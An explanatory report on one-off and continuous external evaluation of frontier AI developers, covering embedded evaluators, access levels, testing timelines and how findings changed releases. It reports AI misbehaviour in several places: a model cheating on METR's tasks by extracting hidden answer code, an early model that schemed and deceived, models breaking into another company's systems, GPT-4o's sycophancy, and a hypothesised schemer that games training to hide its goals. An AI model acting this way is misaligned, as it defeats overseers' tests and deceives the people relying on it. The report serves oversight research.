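# One-off and continuous external evaluation of frontier AI systems

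## What one-off and continuous outside evaluation mean

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold rises as the technology improves, so a company that stops improving its models eventually no longer counts as a frontier developer.

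In an external evaluation, people who do not work for the developer examine its models, or the way it handles them, and report what they find. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also study its behaviour, such as whether it tends to deceive its user or cheat on a task. They can also examine the developer's safeguards, which include the filters on a public product, the company's security, its monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally, and the way it decides that a model is safe to use. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments dealt mostly with capabilities, increasingly with behaviour, and comparatively little with the organisation around the model.

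Few organisations can do this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, is involved in most of the cases relevant here. Accenture, the consulting company, began a partnership with Anthropic in September 2026. Governments have their own bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers also test their own models, usually with far better access than any outsider gets, but they are not independent, because the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also loses money by waiting.

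### Four kinds of timing

An *episodic evaluation* has a start and an end, and usually concerns one model release. The most common kind is *pre-deployment evaluation*, which tests a model before its public release. The developer gives an outside team access to a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model that may differ from the one customers get. The team sends it questions and tasks, typically through an interface much like a customer's, and writes up the results. The British and American government institutes have both done this.

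*Periodic review* repeats an assessment on a fixed schedule, with gaps between rounds. For example, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

An *event-triggered evaluation* is prompted by an event such as an accident or a jump in a model's abilities. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer often sees the trigger first, so the evaluators depend on it to tell them promptly that an evaluation is needed.

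A *continuous evaluation* has no planned end, and evaluators keep their access between investigations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access to the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier promised that such access would be "ongoing". Evaluators with continuous access may still spend a month on one narrow question rather than scrutinize everything constantly, but they don't have to negotiate access again for the next question.

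### What varies besides duration

Much of the current debate is about "embedded" evaluation. An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider whose access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents is comparable to an employee's, whether the stay is short or long. The following three examples all have an end date. When METR first tried embedded evaluation at Anthropic, in March 2026, one person stayed for three weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay, also at OpenAI.

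Continuous evaluation doesn't have to take place on site. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could in principle work remotely, as remote employees do, but they prefer on-site work because it makes sensitive material easier to protect and gives evaluators more context and quicker answers from staff. For the fastest-changing parts of a system, Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring that runs all the time, without anyone visiting, and raises an alert when a released model starts to respond differently.

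Outside evaluators can also get deep access without a standing presence. In a single review in October 2025, METR examined a pilot risk report in which Anthropic assessed the dangers of its own models. Anthropic supplied unredacted internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. This is much more access than an interface to a checkpoint provides.

Who pays for an evaluation is also a separate question from how long it lasts. Whether evaluators visit for a week or stay for years, the developer can pay them, as companies pay their financial auditors, or donors and governments can. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such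 work, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

The right to publish varies just as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on what METR calls high access, and METR could share its top-level conclusions about risk without restriction. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened, so readers got its conclusions and a description of what was missing, but not most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

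AI evaluators have very little power to compel action. A *resident examiner*, a government supervisor assigned to one bank and working largely on its premises, acts under a statute, whereas METR acts under an agreement with the company it examines. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public account of its three weeks at Anthropic describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a problem.

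Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the final checkpoint. Some of the worst risks may arise during *internal deployment*, the developer's use of a model in its own work, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. These are good reasons to give evaluators more access, and to give it earlier, but none of them alone requires evaluators to stay. An evaluator who visited for three weeks with an employee's permissions could address all of them, at least for the systems in use during the visit.

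Charnock and colleagues, who favour continuous evaluation, name deeper access to sensitive information as the main benefit of embedding evaluators. They argue separately for a long stay because developers keep deploying new models internally, giving them new tools and changing how they are monitored, so the findings of a fixed visit go out of date. Evaluators who stay can check that a repair still holds months later, and they don't have to relearn the company's systems each time. This argument is plausible, but a proper test would hold access constant and vary only the length of stay. The usual comparison is between a long engagement with deep access and a short one with shallow access, so it can't show whether any benefit comes from the access or the length. METR's continuous access at Anthropic began only in autumn 2026, so there is very little track record yet.

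### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Judging an evaluation arrangement of any length requires knowing what evaluators learn that is not in the documents, whether they stay independent, how much change they catch, and whether their findings alter decisions.

**Tacit knowledge** is what people know about how their organisation works but have not written down. An engineer may know that nobody reads a certain alert, or that a documented approval step happens after the fact. Good evidence that evaluators have reached this knowledge would be a specific finding that came from talking to staff or watching them work, and that someone reading only the documents had missed. An evaluator's general remark that the visit was illuminating is much weaker evidence. An evaluator's presence can also make this knowledge harder to reach, because staff who know that an outsider is listening may censor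 themselves or move a sensitive discussion elsewhere.

Publication rules make this evidence hard for outsiders to see. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing information from employee discussions at OpenAI unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. Reports written under such terms will probably understate what evaluators learned from talking to employees.

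**Capture** is the drift of an overseer towards the interests or views of the organisation it oversees. It can come through money and future jobs, or through familiarity, since evaluators who spend months learning how a company really works also make friends with its staff. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before they take paid work from a bank they have supervised, and evaluation organisations could rotate their people between developers. But rotation loses some of the knowledge that made a long stay worthwhile, and the existence of a rule shows only that someone took precautions, not that they worked. Better evidence of capture would be a new team finding serious problems that the existing evaluators had passed over, or evaluators' drafts becoming milder before publication.

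An evaluator's agreement with the developer proves nothing by itself. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Evaluators on short engagements can be captured too. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding, so even a team that comes for a week may want to be invited back for the next release. In financial auditing, the benchmark for this kind of dependence is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that evaluators could easily stay below it, because there are so few frontier developers.

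**Coverage** is the share of relevant systems, and of changes to them, that evaluators examine in time to matter. To judge coverage from a report that evaluators tested four checkpoints, a reader also needs to know how many checkpoints the developer used internally and whether the tests came before that use began. The length of the evaluators' stay is a poor measure of coverage. In three weeks at Anthropic, METR dealt with only a subset of one kind of safeguard, and a permanent team of two could easily miss most of what a large company changes in a month.

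How often evaluators need to check depends on what they are evaluating. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-changing things such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, have releases and incidents trigger their own reviews, and use automated monitoring for the fastest-changing behaviour. Charnock and colleagues want continuous evaluation of how developers use AI internally. They accept that periodic review may work as well where systems change slowly, but expect such cases to be uncommon. Both groups tie the schedule to the rate of change, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks, but neither has a measured rate for a particular developer.

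**Influence** is the effect of an evaluator's findings on what the organisation does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that if findings carry little weight in actual decisions, embedded evaluation "may not amount to much". A dated change that follows a finding is reasonable evidence of influence if the developer attributes the change to the finding. METR's three-week visit meets this standard, because it found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. But a quick repair takes little effort. A delayed release or a decision not to use a model would be much stronger evidence, because the company would be giving something up, though it might have done so anyway.

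### Banks and clinical trials as comparisons

Continuous evaluation of AI developers is too new to have much of a track record, so evidence on long-term oversight has to come from other fields. Banking is useful because it has had both visiting and resident inspectors, and because its failures have been public and expensive. Similarly, in clinical trials, monitors visit the hospitals where a trial takes place, while an independent *data monitoring committee* reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend changing or stopping the trial.

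Neither field is an exact model for AI evaluation, because bank examiners and drug regulators have legal powers, some of which lawmakers granted only after disasters. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. AI evaluators mostly work at developers' invitation, though the Illinois audit requirement is a partial exception.

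Banking and medicine also have settled measures of risk. A supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, and a trial's designers name its main outcome before the first patient enrols. AI has no agreed equivalent. Brundage and colleagues note that AI, unlike finance, has no consensus on how large a change in a system should trigger a new assessment. A drug's formula also normally stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

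Because of these differences, some lessons apply to AI evaluation better than others. If bank examiners can grow too close to a bank despite their legal powers, evaluators who work at a company's invitation face at least as great a risk. But when examiners change a bank's conduct, they succeed partly because of those powers, so evaluators without them may not achieve the same result. The data monitoring committee is a closer parallel in this respect, since its formal role is also to make recommendations.

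## Pre-release testing by outside evaluators, 2023 to 2026

Pre-deployment evaluation is the oldest form of outside testing for frontier models. In the first half of 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their public release. Developers also hired individual experts for *red teaming*, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might spend around ten hours with a model, while an evaluation organisation used standard tests that its staff had spent thousands of hours building.

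The practice spread slowly at first. In 2024 the public record showed only one recent case of a leading developer giving an outside evaluation organisation a model before release: Google DeepMind had shared one with the UK institute, and had shared very little. METR seemed to have had no special access since Claude 2, although many people in AI safety assumed that it worked closely with the developers. By September 2024, however, METR was testing OpenAI's o1 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains results from five outside evaluators, and four private red-teaming organisations attacked the model's safeguards as well. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards.)

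### How an engagement works

An outside evaluation begins with a contract, which usually includes a non-disclosure agreement. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they were checking for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

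Good evaluators do much of their work before they see the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, started testing in November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff write and review their experiments, and draft the report of results, before a model arrives. The paper compares this to preregistration in science. Preparing early also saves time when a launch is days away.

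The developer then gives evaluators access to one or more checkpoints through an interface. Evaluators often also ask for a "helpful-only" or "railfree" version, which lacks the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. The developer may also switch off the public product's filters and let evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

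AISI runs its tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two working by hand to draw out the model's best performance. The most intensive tier takes several weeks and can include studies of whether people do better at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search.

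Evaluators usually give the developer preliminary findings before launch, sometimes only days before. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before OpenAI released the model.

Finally, the developer summarises the findings in its system card, and the evaluator may publish its own report, which can differ from the summary. OpenAI's summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol fairly reports the main conclusion and METR's doubts about its own measurement, but omits the measurements and METR's caveat about OpenAI's power to block publication. It also adds OpenAI's explanation for the behaviour that spoiled the test.

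### Two evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol

To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint and a railfree version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR review. METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

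The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range where METR trusts its tests. Excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these figures robust.

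METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the independent measurement contributed little to it.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed them. It added that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot establish whether later models behave better or are just better at avoiding detection, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

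SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested a railfree variant and several checkpoints, including one that OpenAI described as representative of the launch version. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters and suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. It scored 68% on a test of very specialised biology, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5.

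The launch candidate refused outright to do a task about evading the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. The railfree version achieved a record score on the task, using a known method that SecureBio thought would be inconvenient in practice. If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it would not have learned what the model could do.

Neither SecureBio nor METR published the dates of its access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Their experiences suggest that short engagements suit some questions better than others. A test of biological knowledge has an answer key, and SecureBio could run it on each new model. METR needed the model to attempt long tasks honestly, and when the model didn't, METR would have had to redesign tasks or collect new data to fix the measurement.

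### How much evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common vocabulary for these arrangements that treats access to the model, information about it and time separately.

Access to the model comes in three depths:

- *Black-box* access lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. It can include earlier checkpoints and helpful-only versions.
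- *Grey-box* access gives a partial view inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Evaluators may also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data.
- *White-box* access opens everything, including the model's internal calculations, and lets evaluators change how further training works.

Deeper access helps because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses, and the model's output probabilities give a more precise estimate than a handful of sampled answers. But deep enough access also creates a security risk, since it might let someone reconstruct parts of the model.

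The information a developer shares covers its training data, its deployment settings, its own test results and its safety measures. Charnock and colleagues grade each of these as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal test results, a minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no assurance, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A comprehensive one would include full reports and transcripts.

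Charnock and colleagues then combine model access, information and time into three access levels. Access level 1 (AL1) pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. AL1 and AL2 require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but they acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

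Outside evaluators of the same model can have different levels of access. METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI had what OpenAI calls extensive grey-box access to test the model's safeguards. AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, as well as the reasoning and live verdicts of the system that screens the model's answers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with white-box access.

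Even AL3 covers only model internals and documents, with no interviews with staff or observation of their work, so an evaluator with the highest level of access could still miss most of a company's tacit knowledge. AISI partly addresses this by asking for regular technical discussions with the developer's testing team before and during an evaluation.

### How long evaluators get

Developers often don't disclose how much time evaluators had to test a model. The most useful collection of figures is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked against system cards and evaluators' reports. The table combines it with figures from other sources.

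| Model and release | Evaluator | Disclosed time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several outside groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen, quoting Google |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | miclchen, quoting METR |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | miclchen, quoting METR |
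| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | miclchen, quoting OpenAI and METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | About a week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
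| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, April 2 to 9 | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | More than a month, from June 3 | OpenAI |

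SecureBio's own report confirms the GPT-5.5 dates, but most of the other rows depend on miclchen's transcription. The two figures for o3 may not conflict, since 15 working days make three weeks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues write "less than a week" in one place and "1 week" in another. The difference is small, since Anthropic gave AISI the model on September 22 and launched it on September 29. An access window can also overstate how much testing was done. Some of the groups testing Gemini 1.5 Pro worked on it only one to three days a week.

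Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Most of the periods in the table are far shorter. METR's access to GPT-5 would just reach 20 business days if it lasted until release day, but it is unclear whether it did. The red-teaming of GPT-5.6 lasted longer, but it focused on safeguards, and some of it took place after June 26, when OpenAI had already released the model to a limited set of organisations.

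An outside evaluator with too little time may be unable to produce a result. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5 without a formal assessment from Apollo.

During the longer, four-week access period, a developer may keep changing the model, so evaluators may end up testing something quite different from what customers get. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but nobody has settled how similar the two would need to be.

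### What the findings changed

The best-documented effects of this testing are repairs to safeguards. AISI tested GPT-5.6's protections over several rounds, and OpenAI changed the system after each set of findings. In every round, often within hours, AISI found universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also says it dealt with all the four private organisations' findings before launch.

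OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to AISI's findings and published an unflattering account of the episode. As far as the public record shows, it did not delay the release, even though AISI's attacks had kept succeeding. Whether OpenAI should have waited depends on how much the remaining weaknesses mattered given its other defences, such as suspending accounts that show signs of misuse.

According to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The article concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a little strong, since outside red-teamers had also tested the model, but they did so as part of OpenAI's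 own campaign, and OpenAI reported their results.

Similar work took place at Anthropic. Both companies have given AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with details of how the safeguards worked. Charnock and colleagues cite these exercises as examples of evaluations that helped companies improve their protections.

In May 2025, Apollo Research came closer than any other outside evaluator to vetoing a release. It had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version after working on the problem. Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour, however, so the company might have made the same decision without Apollo's advice.

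Outside results can also affect how a developer classifies a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Part of the evidence came from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's internal tests supported the same classification, so it is hard to tell how much Irregular's result affected it.

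Other findings had no visible effect. OpenAI's summary of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol mentions no change to the model in response to the cheating. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might come from training the model to be more persistent, and released the model to the public 13 days after METR published its report. METR had not asked for a delay. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards after the limited release and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. SecureBio's summary records no response from OpenAI.

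The public record probably overstates outside evaluators' influence in some ways and understates it in others. Developers have much more reason to publicise a quick fix than a warning they ignored. But a company that postponed a launch because of an outside finding might never say so, and its evaluators might be unable to.

### Government institutes as repeat visitors

AISI keeps its tests and results from one release to the next, and regularly runs its tests on public models to get a baseline. OpenAI describes its work with AISI as an ongoing partnership, and planned further tests of GPT-5.6's safeguards after launch. The American institute has a similar role. OpenAI lists both institutes, along with Irregular, among the outside bodies that tested GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities. The two governments also have an agreement that led to joint testing.

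This continuity comes from people and test suites, and evaluators can have it without being based at the developer. Private testers can have it too. OpenAI says its long-standing red-teamers learn its policies and safeguards over many launches and build up their methods of attack. The developer still decides what such evaluators may see for each model.

AISI also has to protect what it learns, so it limits information to named groups of staff and uses code names for each company and pre-release exercise. It wants safeguards against developers too, including guarantees that they won't record its test questions, since a company could train a future model on them. Being part of a government gives AISI national security expertise that private evaluators may lack, but its *Early lessons* describes it as a "constructive partner" to developers and says the science is too young for evaluators to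 certify a model as safe.

The American government may have gone further with GPT-5.6. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that the government cleared the model for public release on June 26, under a voluntary framework for access before launch. Because the framework was voluntary, a refusal to clear the model would presumably have had more political than legal force.

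### The case for testing at release

The strongest argument for pre-release testing is its timing. Before a launch, a company has to decide whether a model and its safeguards are good enough, and an evaluator's findings can still affect that decision. Most of the repairs described above happened in the last weeks before a release. An evaluator who reported at a time unrelated to a release might find it harder to get the company's attention.

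Evaluators can also compare results across models. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones, but the comparison still indicates a considerable improvement.

Such comparisons are safest within a single report. According to OpenAI's July 2026 system card, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on Irregular's main test. When Irregular later compared the same model with Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226. The challenges or the conditions had presumably changed, so comparing Astra's new score with GPT-5.6 Sol's old one would exaggerate the progress between them.

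Pre-release testing also requires fairly little time and effort. Automated tests take days, an evaluator can use them on models from several companies, and the developer mainly has to provide an interface and answer questions. However, Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant scientific and engineering support.

Evaluators who work from their own offices are also less likely to lose their independence through familiarity with the developer, though they still want to be invited back. But distance leaves them dependent on the developer for facts they can't check themselves, as METR was when its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

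A pre-release result applies to the version the evaluators tested. In August 2026, OpenAI released a changed version of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name but kept the July version in its coding product.

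## What changes after a test is finished

Developers often change a model and keep its name, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. A good test result for the old version can then reassure people about a system they are no longer using. The best-documented case of such a change going wrong is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The update released on April 24 and 25 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

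In the further training for each update, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

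Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the new version's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and a small number of customers tried it. The automated results were generally good and the customers liked it, but some of the staff testers felt that the model was slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI trusted the favorable results over the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

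OpenAI mentions no outside test of the update in its account. The company used external red-teamers for frontier models and risky new kinds of products, so it would not normally have used them for a routine update.

Users noticed the problem almost immediately. One user, posing as someone with an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and got them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the model's previous version. Willison (2025) wrote on his software blog that several journalists had contacted him about the story by Wednesday.

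A one-off outside test of the original GPT-4o could not have caught this, because the training that caused it happened almost a year later. Testing the April version before launch would have given outsiders a chance, but only if they had thought to measure sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had that version and still missed the problem. Outsiders would also have had to persuade OpenAI, which had just overruled its own testers.

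An early test could still have helped indirectly. If evaluators had built a sycophancy test in 2024 and OpenAI had rerun it on every update, the jump in sycophancy in April 2025 might have been obvious. That requires a reusable test and the discipline to rerun it, but evaluators don't have to stay at the company. Embedded evaluators, however, might also have heard about the testers' unease, which didn't show up in any score.

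### Other ways a tested system changes

OpenAI changed GPT-4o by training it further. A developer can also get quite different behaviour out of the same trained model, in several ways:

- It can give the model new tools and permissions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal systems that can read a company's private code, write experimental code and start training runs. A test of the same model as a chatbot would not cover any of this.
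- It can write better prompts or better software around the model. When METR (2026) ran the same tasks in two evaluation systems, it estimated o3's time horizon at 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other. On a larger set of tasks the gap nearly vanished, so the effect is not always large.
- It can allow more computing per answer, which gives the model more room to reason or to try again. METR checks whether a model ran out of this allowance during a test, because too small an allowance makes the model look weaker than it is.
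- It can alter the safeguards. Employees often use helpful-only versions, and OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt softened much of GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours, with no training at all.

These changes also combine. Kwon and Casper point out that one tested system can become several variants, each adapted to a different job, and that models working together may behave in ways that none of them did alone. Changes can make a system safer too, and then an old report overstates the danger.

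### Risks that arise before any release

The public discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because so many people were using it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment, where only employees use a model, produces none of the usual warning signs, such as user complaints, press coverage or independent research, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. Internal deployment may also have no clear starting date, because staff try a model as an experiment, come to rely on it and gradually give it more permissions. There is then no launch before which evaluators could test the model.

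Training can create risks even earlier. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to do *training-run assessments*, which examine how a developer trained a model as well as how the finished model behaves. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming model could pass every test of the final checkpoint if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody could follow its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations.

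Earlier in training, the same model would probably be easier to catch. In the scenario Apollo finds most plausible, a model learns during long training tasks that it can protect its own goals by playing along with whatever gets a high score. At first it has to work this out in its written reasoning, where people can read it, but with practice it may no longer need to. Some evidence supports the early part of this scenario. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models reason during training about how they will be graded, and this seems to increase as training continues.

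Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test versions of the model from the middle of training. They could simply send their tests to the developer to run, so Apollo thinks pilots could begin right away.
- In a data inspection, they look at what the model learned from, including example answers, practice tasks and the model's scored attempts.
- In a process review, they read a log of what went wrong during training and what the developer did about it. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until a warning sign disappears may have taught the model only to stop showing it.

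Outsiders inspecting the data for OpenAI's April 2025 update would have seen the new thumbs-up signal before launch. They might not have objected, since OpenAI's staff knew about it and thought it was an improvement.

Apollo's author puts the chance that the central claim is true, that scheming would be detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect afterwards, at a little over 50%. Nobody has yet found this kind of schemer outside an experiment, so nobody knows whether the tests would work. Apollo also plans to do such assessments itself, which gives it an interest in the conclusion. The biggest practical obstacle is that developers keep their training data and methods secret, because these are among their most valuable property. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the small amount of data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

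Training-run assessments don't have to delay a release, because evaluators work during training. This would relieve the time pressure that makes much pre-release testing shallow. But an assessment that ends with the training run is still episodic, and it would miss any tools or permissions the developer adds later.

### How old the evidence gets

Suppose evaluators review a developer every T months, each review takes L months to produce results, and capability doubles every D months. Each result describes the system as it was L months earlier and stays in use for T months, until the next result replaces it. The evidence in use is therefore L + T/2 months old on average, and T + L months old just before it is replaced. By then, capability can have grown by a factor of 2^((T + L)/D) since the review began.

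If a capability doubles every four months and test results take one month, the capability grows about 9.5-fold between one test and the results of the next when reviews are yearly, and 2-fold when they are quarterly.

The usual source for D is the growth of METR's time horizons. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's published data as of October 2026 gave a doubling time of about 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. METR's January analysis gave a shorter doubling time, 89 days, for models since 2024. The table uses all three values and assumes that results take a month.

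| Time between reviews | Average age of evidence | Growth if D = 4 months | Growth if D = 129 days | Growth if D = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months | 9.5-fold | 8.4-fold | 22-fold |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 2.0-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| None (constant presence) | 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |

METR's confidence interval for the 129-day estimate gives a range of about 6-fold to 14-fold for yearly reviews, but only 1.7-fold to 2.3-fold for quarterly ones. Replacing yearly reviews with quarterly ones brings most of the benefit, and going from quarterly reviews to a constant presence adds much less.

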